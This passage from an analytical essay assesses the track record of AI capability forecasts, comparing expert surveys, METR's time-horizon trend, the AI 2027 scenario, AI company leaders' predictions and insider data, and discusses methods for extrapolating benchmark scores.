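If her probabilities were right, about four of the easier achievements and one of the harder ones should happen by 31 December. With more than four months left, three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones had happened. She estimates that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and logistics roughly on schedule. She scored her own forecasts, with help from two AI models, and notes that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

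### What AI researchers expected

The longest record of practitioners' forecasts comes from surveys of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. In Katja Grace's first survey, in 2016, 352 respondents predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a school essay and winning at poker. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 and found that six milestones had come earlier than the median predicted date and six were late.

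In Alexander's table, 11 of the milestones had median dates of 2023 or earlier, and by his grading 11 had happened by then, but only five were on both lists. The researchers were right about the pace of progress but poor at predicting its order. They expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, which it had not done, and to write simple Python programs by 2026, which it did in 2021. Alexander calls his grading subjective, and in his later tables he no longer counts two of the 11 as achieved.

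Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with mostly new respondents. This time, nine milestones had come earlier than the median date by 2023 and none had come later, but none could yet have been late because the earliest median date was 2024. Better evidence against the researchers' forecasts is that they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early.

Three of the nine had already happened when Grace asked. For example, an AI beat champion poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. ChatGPT achieved five more about three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

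Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for an easy, medium or hard problem. If they did, their predicted dates would slip by six years between surveys six years apart. The median slip was three years, halfway between six and the zero expected of a stable forecast. The same answer of "in about six years" can look prescient or foolish, depending on whether the milestone takes six years or three months.

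Forecasts for the hardest problems moved earlier but were still too late. The median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066 in 2016 and 2037 in 2022. If the open questions that AI settled in mid-2026 meet that standard, the 2016 forecast was 40 years too late and the 2022 forecast was 11 years too late.

AI researchers' forecasts could depend more on the wording of a question than on anything the researchers knew, so a person who defers to them on this subject is largely deferring to whoever wrote the question. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When the question was about every occupation, the median was 2138. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a similar gap in the 2023 survey.

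*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey, gave a reason to expect better forecasts from experts, who could use the steady improvement in AI performance in several areas to make their predictions. The AI Digest respondents had recent scores to extend and did roughly this. Most of the researchers in 2022 apparently did not, since they predicted future dates for milestones that AI had already passed.

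### How METR's trend line did

METR's time-horizon trend is the best-known forecast by people who model AI trends, and it can be tested against models released later. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, published in March 2025, estimated that the time horizon doubles every seven months. It based this on models from GPT-2 in 2019, with a 50% horizon of two seconds, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 50 minutes.

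Greenblatt (2025) calculated a second trend line in August, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, finding that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year. The table extends the March line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the August line from GPT-5, so each uses only figures available at the time.

| Model | Released | March line, doubling every 7 months | August line, doubling every 135 days | METR's estimate |
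|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.4 hours | – | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 hours | 5.8 hours | about 12 hours |

Both lines were too low, and the March line, which follows the long-run trend, missed by more. After less than a year, its forecast for Opus 4.6 was too low by a factor of 4.6. If the time horizon is as volatile as the fitted pattern in technology costs implies, that miss is about one and a half standard deviations, which is large but not shocking. METR's uncertainty range for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, includes the August line's forecast but not the March line's.

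Longer records gave better forecasts in the data on technology costs, but here the recent rate did better, at least for six months. The March paper's projection that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031 also looks too late. Reaching that length from 12 hours takes 3.8 more doublings, which would be complete by about April 2028 at one doubling every seven months, or by July 2027 at one every 135 days.

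Theories that predicted a sudden jump have not always been more accurate than the trend line. Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments that larger training runs would make progress in 2025 exceptionally fast, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's time horizon was 2.3 hours, so a forecast of eight hours would have been too high by a factor of 3.5, while the March trend line was too low by a factor of 1.6.

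*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's time horizons after allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. A modeller can therefore trust METR's growth rate more than its time horizon for any one AI model.

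Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line fitted to the early years partly reflects that easy stretch, so it could have overestimated later growth in time horizons. Instead, growth sped up after models reached the harder tasks, which makes the recent improvement more impressive than the longer horizons alone suggest.

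### AI 2027

The best-known scenario built on these trends is *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. It forecast that the time horizon would grow faster than exponentially as AI began to speed up AI research. Readers compared the scenario with events in August 2025 in a thread on the forum LessWrong, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The scenario forecast a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month, but the best actual score was about 75%, and it had reached only 80.9% by the end of the year.

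One reader noted that the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve reached a time horizon of four hours, at 80% success, by the end of 2025. The record was 25 minutes in August 2025 and 1.5 hours in April 2026, so the curve was at least 2.7 times too high at the end of 2025. An ordinary exponential trend would have been more accurate for that year.

The scenario has done better on AI's contribution to research. Mowshowitz reports METR's finding, from November 2026, that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because of AI's own work. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. The scenario thus overestimated benchmark progress in 2025 and possibly underestimated research automation in 2026. Its authors have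 since moved their forecasts earlier.

### Effects on real work

Forecasts of what AI does outside tests have a worse record, with errors in both directions. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers who maintained open-source software. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, while economists expected a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20% of their time.

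These practitioners were forecasting their own work with tools that many of them already used. They had plenty of experience but poor feedback, because a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. Consulting METR's trend line would not have corrected their forecasts either, since it was rising throughout.

The slowdown did not last. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that a later METR study found developers working 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. That estimate is probably too low, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, so the comparison likely left out the tasks on which it helped most. The experts of 2025 may have predicted a speedup too early, but a forecast about the tools of early 2025 has to be scored on those tools.

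Companies' internal records show a similar gap between tests and work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecast time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, estimates that extend METR's series were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in real work and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizon in the *AI 2027* scenario was more than 110 times as long as either company's.

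Naam's comparison is indirect because his estimates come from an index of many benchmarks converted into time horizons, not straight from METR's tests. The conversion could account for part of the gap. METR had also warned that its tasks are tidier than a professional's job. Even so, a 33-fold error is more than five doublings. At one doubling every seven months, a forecast that assumed the trend applied to everyday work would be about three years too early.

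Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar jump from tests to work in a well-known forecast about radiologists. In 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about analysing images and was wrong about the timing. He was an expert on neural networks but an outsider to hospitals, where radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses.

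On biological risk, by contrast, forecasters guessed too low. AI Digest's respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and it did. A "high" rating meant that a model could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or help someone with basic training create a known one. Many respondents considered only whether AI could invent something truly new, not whether it could help beginners.

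Epoch AI mentions another study in which both biology experts and superforecasters drastically underestimated such help. But OpenAI sets its own risk ratings, so the survey question partly tested whether people could predict the company's judgement. On two other risks, cybersecurity and models' ability to act on their own, the respondents gave probabilities of 60% and 65% to increases that did happen.

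### A forecast that nobody can score yet

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means a commercial AI system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. These dates assume AGI arrives this century, so the headline "AGI by 2050" overstates the panel's confidence. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which would put even odds somewhere in the 2050s.

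The panel's near-term forecasts already look low. Before the survey closed, METR published a Claude Mythos result that exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours for the end of 2026 and was within half an hour of the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

Superforecasters have revised their views of AI faster than experts have. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked panelists to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The two groups now nearly agree, so choosing between them matters less for this question than it did in 2022.

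Past accuracy is little help in judging these long-range forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

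## What do AI company insiders know that outsiders do not, and what biases them?

The best reason to defer to an AI company's staff is that they have seen results the public has not. For some results, we know when the staff and the public each first saw them, so we can estimate how far ahead the staff are.

### What insiders see first

Outsiders normally see almost none of the information that Anthropic let METR's staff study inside the company between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the scores of unreleased models, the computing power used in each kind of training, the company's forecasts for a future model and its estimates of how much AI speeds up its research.

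Insiders also know about failures. A trend modeller's chart contains only the models that companies chose to release. If a company abandons one in three of its large training runs, its staff know that progress is less reliable than it looks on the chart.

Insiders also know more about new methods, because small experiments can't always show what a method is worth. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. An academic who tried it on a small model might give up on it. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and asks them to publish the results.

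Staff also use AI heavily in their own work, but this experience is less informative than it seems. *wunan's shortform* discusses an Anthropic document in which heavy users of the company's AI reported a median speed-up of 2x and an average above 3x. wunan didn't believe these figures, because METR's trial with software developers had shown that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In May 2026, METR reviewed another Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

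### How many months ahead are they?

The table compares the dates of four internal results with when the public saw something equivalent. The two Anthropic rows come from charts described in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). One uses *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The other uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. In one place, the article gives September 2026 as the release date of Claude Fable 5.2, but Anthropic released the model in November.

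| Internal result | Date | Public equivalent | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Fan Hui | October 2015 | Announcement, January 2016 | over 3 months |
| OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 | August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | 7 months |
| Anthropic model with a loss of 0.238 | August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (0.237), November 2026 | 3 months |
| Anthropic model with an AECI of 181.8 | September 2026 | None by early December | over 2 months |

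Anthropic's best internal model in November had an AECI of 186.3, which was 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. The company's released models had gained 9.5 points between June and November, or 1.9 a month. The gap is equivalent to 3.6 months of progress at that rate, or two months at the faster rate of its internal models since August.

A lead of two to seven months matters a great deal for some questions. Participants in the 2022 tournament were still forecasting benchmark scores that October, about two months after GPT-4 was finished, and anyone who had tested it could have corrected those forecasts. But the same lead hardly helps settle whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2047.

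A steady lead also matters less than it seems because the public trend already reflects it, so inside knowledge is most valuable when the trend is about to change. An outsider who extends Anthropic's released scores at 1.9 points a month would predict a score of 186.3 around the end of February 2027, without knowing that the November model exists.

That may have happened in 2026. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump in the spring and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Including Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimate of recent AECI growth from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate.

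Insiders can also misread their own numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower pretraining loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scored 149 on AECI and GPT-4.5 only 137. The difference came from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards good answers, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Someone at OpenAI who relied on the loss would have picked the weaker model. According to 机器之心, METR found that since early 2026 OpenAI's loss has been falling 4 to 10 times as fast as before, with no comparable acceleration in its benchmark index.

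### What the compute disclosure changed

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from data such as chip purchases and prices. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that public estimates for Anthropic's models had typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

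backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, started a discussion in which another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, checked his own estimate. He had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Claude Opus 4 models. If they used less than 10²⁶, he was at least three times too high. Part of the gap could come from how precisely the chips calculate, since less precise operations are faster and a chip can do more of them. He now guesses that training took half as much hardware as he had thought. He also points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶.

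An error like this affects any forecast that turns compute into capability. A simple version of such a forecast is:

score = a + b × log₁₀(C)

C is training compute, and b is the number of points gained each time compute grows tenfold. In an invented example, an old model used 10²⁵ operations and scored 100, and a new one scored 130. An outsider thinks the new model used 10²⁶·⁵ operations (about 3 × 10²⁶), but it used 10²⁶.

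| | Outsider's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the new model | 10²⁶·⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Points per tenfold increase, b | 30 / 1.5 = 20 | 30 / 1 = 30 |
| Forecast score at 10²⁷ operations | 130 + 0.5 × 20 = 140 | 130 + 1 × 30 = 160 |

The outsider's forecast for the next model is 20 points too low, but the same error can make a forecast too early. Suppose a forecaster believes that some ability requires 10²⁸ operations and that compute grows fourfold a year. The wait is 2.5 years if the starting point is 3 × 10²⁶ operations and 3.3 years if it is 10²⁶.

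An outsider who overestimates how much compute has grown will also underestimate how much better methods have contributed. Suppose a new model performs as well as the old methods would have with 100 times the compute. If the outsider thinks compute grew 30-fold, they will credit algorithms with only a 3.3-fold gain. But if compute actually grew tenfold, the gain from algorithms was also tenfold. The outsider will then overestimate how much progress would slow if chips ran short. Still, Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies need it to test new methods, so a shortage would slow algorithmic progress too.

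Forecasts that extend a score by date, such as METR's time-horizon trend, don't use compute, so the disclosure doesn't affect them. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of forecasting the benchmark scores of AI agents, and their inputs included both compute and release dates. Only the methods that use compute need correcting. Even those wouldn't need it if every past compute estimate were too high by the same factor and the forecaster extended the same inflated series, because the errors would cancel out.

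### Outsiders who relied on inside data

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved in small steps for most of 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* described only a slight further shift. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, and the project changed its forecasts within a week.

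METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

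The forecast concerns a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance before 2029. All the update's authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. They used several methods:

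| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| The recent rate of progress, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported gains in productivity | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on data from the same company. If Anthropic's recent progress is unusual or temporary, those methods will all be wrong. The straight-line extrapolation is trend modelling, but no outsider could have made it without METR's access.

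METR is very uncertain about its estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how it analysed AECI, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true overall figure were 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that speedup, its contribution would be about 1.2, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt expected for 2026. So if the true figure is at the low end of METR's range, the outsiders were right and the project had little reason to move its dates.

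A careful outsider could have predicted some of this. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5.

### Money, colleagues and a view of one laboratory

AI companies raise money from investors who will pay more if they think powerful AI is close, so the companies have an incentive to make optimistic forecasts, most directly about revenue. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* listed a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below its earlier projections. The outsiders in AI Digest's survey, by contrast, had greatly underestimated AI companies' 2025 revenue.

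Employees also have a financial stake, since many own shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Someone whose finances depend on that price can be biased without lying, by looking harder for flaws in bad news than in good news.

Self-selection may bias insiders more than money does. A researcher who thinks AI will transform the world by 2030 has a strong reason to join an AI company, and one who thinks the technology is overrated has a reason to work elsewhere. Companies also recruit by telling people how important the work will be. Most employees therefore already agreed with each other when they joined, so a thousand employees with the same forecast should count for much less than a thousand independent opinions.

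Insiders also know only their own lab well. Anthropic could plot its own unreleased models on its index, but it had no such score for the model OpenAI was withholding in November.

Some incentives favour later dates, because a company that says its AI is speeding up AI research invites regulation. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, where the central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but a company trying to make progress sound fast would have said the factor was about two.

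### Scoring Amodei, Altman and Musk

The heads of AI companies make many predictions but rarely attach probabilities, so their predictions can't be given Brier scores. The table lists well-known predictions with checkable dates.

| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), August 2023: a model could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation within two or three years | August 2026 | Broadly right |
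| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Wrong for the industry as a whole |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025: AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output in 2025 | End of 2025 | Half right |
| Altman, June 2025: 2026 will probably bring systems that can work out new insights | End of 2026 | Right |
| Elon Musk (Tesla), October 2016: a Tesla will drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017 | End of 2017 | Wrong |
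| Musk, April 2019: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | End of 2020 | Wrong |
| Musk (by then also head of xAI), March 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | End of 2025 | Wrong |

In October 2025, Amodei defended his forecast about code by saying that it had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. That claim is much narrower than the forecast, but it shows why the forecast was wrong. He was looking at programmers who had the newest tools and strong reasons to use them, and he expected everyone else to catch up within months.

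Altman's prediction about agents was right about the technology, since programmers were using coding agents by the end of 2025. The effect on companies' output is much harder to find. An October 2026 study listed in AI Forecast Ledger found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review it. His prediction about new insights did better, because AI agents had settled open questions in mathematics by August 2026.

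Musk has the worst record. His forecasts about cars should have been the easiest to get right, because he ran the company, saw its test data and could set its priorities. But he was also selling cars with an optional self-driving package, so he stood to profit if buyers believed his dates.

Every failed prediction in the table expected something to happen sooner than it did. The two clear successes were about what AI could do, while most of the failures were about how widely people would use it, which AI company staff have less inside knowledge about. A list of famous predictions isn't a fair sample, though, because people remember the boldest ones.

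The most important predictions are still unresolved. Anthropic's window for powerful AI, late 2026 or early 2027, has just begun. When *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) appeared in April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted human-level AI within five years, so their predictions run until 2030.

### Is it just self-interest?

If share prices explained the early dates, people without shares should expect slower progress. Many do, such as the superforecasters whose median for human-level AI was 2047. But the AI Futures Project, a non-profit funded by donations and grants (*AI Futures Project*), expects progress about as fast as the companies do. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. It is therefore hard to argue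 that he predicts fast progress to raise the share price.

He and his colleagues also predicted faster progress than occurred, a mistake that people blame on self-interest. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. They had no shares to sell, so a forecast that is too early is poor evidence of a financial motive.

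The comparison shows that owning stock can't be the whole explanation for the companies' forecasts, but beliefs that insiders have in common with Kokotajlo's group could still bias both. Kokotajlo is a former insider, his group now relies on Anthropic's data, and people who worry about AI are more likely to join such a group. A non-profit that warns about AI can also attract donors and readers by forecasting an early date.

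Anthropic surveyed its own staff in August 2026, and *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared their answers with those of American adults surveyed the same month. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults.

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
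| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% (those with jobs) |
| Say AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% (those who use AI at work) |

The groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected more unemployment. The researchers concluded that the groups disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and that they have had different experiences of using it.

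Anthropic's staff probably mean what they say in the survey. More than half expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, which is uncomfortable to believe about one's own career, and no single answer could affect the company's value. They could still be wrong, and the survey can't show whether they have better information or whether people who already held these views were more likely to join. Staff also do different work from most Americans, and AI is unusually good at programming. A comparison with programmers at companies that don't build AI would have been more informative, especially if someone had also asked Anthropic's staff the same questions before they joined.

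### Why secret information seems better than it is

Outsiders are also biased when they listen to insiders, because people tend to treat information as better when it is secret. The psychologists Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd (2014) call this the *secrecy heuristic*. In one of their experiments, people read real US government documents about foreign policy and rated a document's quality more highly when the researchers described it as secret rather than public. In another, people judged a decision more favorably if it was based on secret information.

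This bias could easily affect how people read METR's assessment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the removed evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be partly right, but METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain about what it all means. METR had already seen that evidence when it chose a range of 1.3 to 3, so a reader who moves to the top of the range because METR "must have seen something" is counting the evidence twice.

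Some of this secrecy is also unnecessary. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI does and how they divide their computing power. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies could publish each model's training compute right away, since they already know it. Outsiders could use these exact figures to correct their forecasts properly, whereas disclosures such as "most" and "less than 10²⁶" are too vague for that.

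## Which features of AI progress favour which source?

Exact figures would help some AI forecasts much more than others. Extending a trend worked well for solar modules and badly for genome sequencing. The arithmetic was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the subject. Six features make a subject easier for trend modellers or practitioners to forecast: how long and smooth its record is, whether its inputs are public, whether its score has a ceiling, whether a new method is near, whether people can change the outcome, and whether someone measures the result or judges it.

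### Long records and short ones

A short record leaves a trend modeller unsure of the true rate of change. Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives a three-year forecast a standard error of about 3.5 times the yearly volatility if it is based on one yearly change, and 2.1 times if it is based on seven. Modellers could extend decades of fairly steady decline in solar module costs, but the record for DNA sequencing costs was short and had a sudden drop in the middle.

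Most AI benchmarks have short records because models soon score too high for the tests to measure further progress. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on the MMLU exam questions rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, compared with about 90% for human experts. They find that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years of release. A trend modeller therefore has to combine several tests into one index, or use a measure like METR's time horizon, which goes back to 2019.

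A real change is also hard to recognise in a noisy series. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compared Claude Opus 4.6 with the time-horizon trend since 2024. The model was slightly above the trend at 50% success, but well within the margin of error, and almost exactly on it at 80%. METR later concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. This change was not clear from the public series, so Anthropic's staff were better placed to notice it.

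### Inputs that outsiders can see

Extending a trend in scores over time requires no information about how companies achieved them, but practitioners have an advantage when a forecast relies on the causes of those scores and the causes are secret. In 2004, anyone could read the US genome institute's reasons for expecting cheaper sequencing. AI companies publish much less, and outsiders overestimated the training compute of Anthropic's models until the company corrected them. Sarma and colleagues add that better algorithms may matter more than better hardware, and that outsiders struggle to forecast algorithmic improvements that come from unpublished techniques.

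Spending is easier to see. Sarma and colleagues cite large technology firms' investment of more than $300 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025. They treat this as a useful signal because the firms are risking their own money, but not as independent confirmation of the firms' forecasts. The biggest investors often make the boldest predictions, and some may be spending mainly because they fear falling behind a competitor.

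### Floors and ceilings

The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects on which reviewers judge an AI agent's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A modeller who assumed the score had risen from zero over the year before October 2025, and extended that rise in a straight line, would have forecast about 5%.

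Extrapolating a score in a straight line fails when the score is near its floor, because ability can improve for a long time before the score moves. Suppose a freelance project has 20 steps and an agent must get all of them right. If it succeeds on each step 83% of the time, it completes 0.83²⁰, or 2.4%, of projects. A modest improvement to 96% on each step raises that to 44%.

Near a ceiling the opposite happens, because few unsolved questions remain and they tend to be the hardest. A *logistic transformation* allows for both effects. It converts a score, p, into the logarithm of its odds:

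L = ln(p / (1 − p))

L, the log-odds of the score, can take any value, so a modeller can extend its trend as a straight line and convert the result back into a score that always lies between 0% and 100%. A gain of 1 in L raises a score from 5% to about 13%, from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%.

There is a theory behind this choice of curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer is:

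1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the AI model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability rises steadily, the chance of answering the question correctly follows an S-curve, and L rises in a straight line.

This can be tried on three scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic questions. The best score in early 2025 was 8%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 37% that November, and Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% a year later. The table shows three curves, each fitted first to the two scores from 2025 and then to the two latest.

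| Curve | Forecast for November 2026 | Forecast for November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 72% | 111% |
| Exponential | 232% | 149% |
| Logistic | 85% | 93% |
| Actual | 74.2% | – |

The straight line was almost exactly right for 2026, because an S-curve is nearly straight in the middle. It was also closer than the logistic curve, perhaps because the exam's questions vary widely in difficulty, which makes the rise more gradual than it would be for a single question. (Fable 5.2 could also use tools, so its score may not be fully comparable with the earlier ones.) But the same straight-line method gives an impossible forecast for 2027.

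Both scores rose by about three percentage points a month, but in log-odds the Remote Labor Index rose about 60% faster. Switching to log-odds doesn't give a modeller the growth rate of a test with almost no history. A modeller who applied the exam's 2025 growth in log-odds to the index would have forecast 23% for November 2026, which is much better than 5% but still far too low.

It also needs the right ceiling. If a tenth of the exam's questions had wrong official answers, the highest sensible score would be 90%, and the logistic forecast for 2027 would fall from 93% to 87%. People who have studied the questions can help a modeller set the ceiling, but they can't settle everything. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters in AI Digest's 2025 survey expected scores to rise quickly to around 90%, but the best score was 80.9%. Epoch AI found this puzzling, because only 5% to 10% of the problems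 were probably flawed, and the many models it had tested had together solved 87%.

Time horizons can in principle grow without limit, but a given set of tasks can only measure them up to a point. Understanding AI pointed out that because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, it was difficult to put an upper limit on its ability or to tell whether progress had really sped up. Cotra doubted that her colleagues could build software tasks long enough to keep measuring new models. Without such tasks, trend modellers can still extrapolate, but they have no reliable new data to check their forecasts against.

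### When a new method is near

A trend reflects the methods that produced it, so practitioners can have an advantage when they know a new method is coming. They predicted cheap DNA sequencing better than anyone could have by extending a trend line, because they knew a different kind of machine was on its way. Go specialists could see a similar change coming from the first neural networks for the game.

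The clearest case in AI is the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best forecasts six months ahead came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

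This was a structural break, and a modeller who fitted one line to all the data would have forecast too little progress. But nobody could fit a separate line to reasoning models until some existed, so the test can help modellers adjust to a break but not predict one. Several other accelerating curves also fitted each measure well, and their forecasts for a few years ahead can differ greatly.

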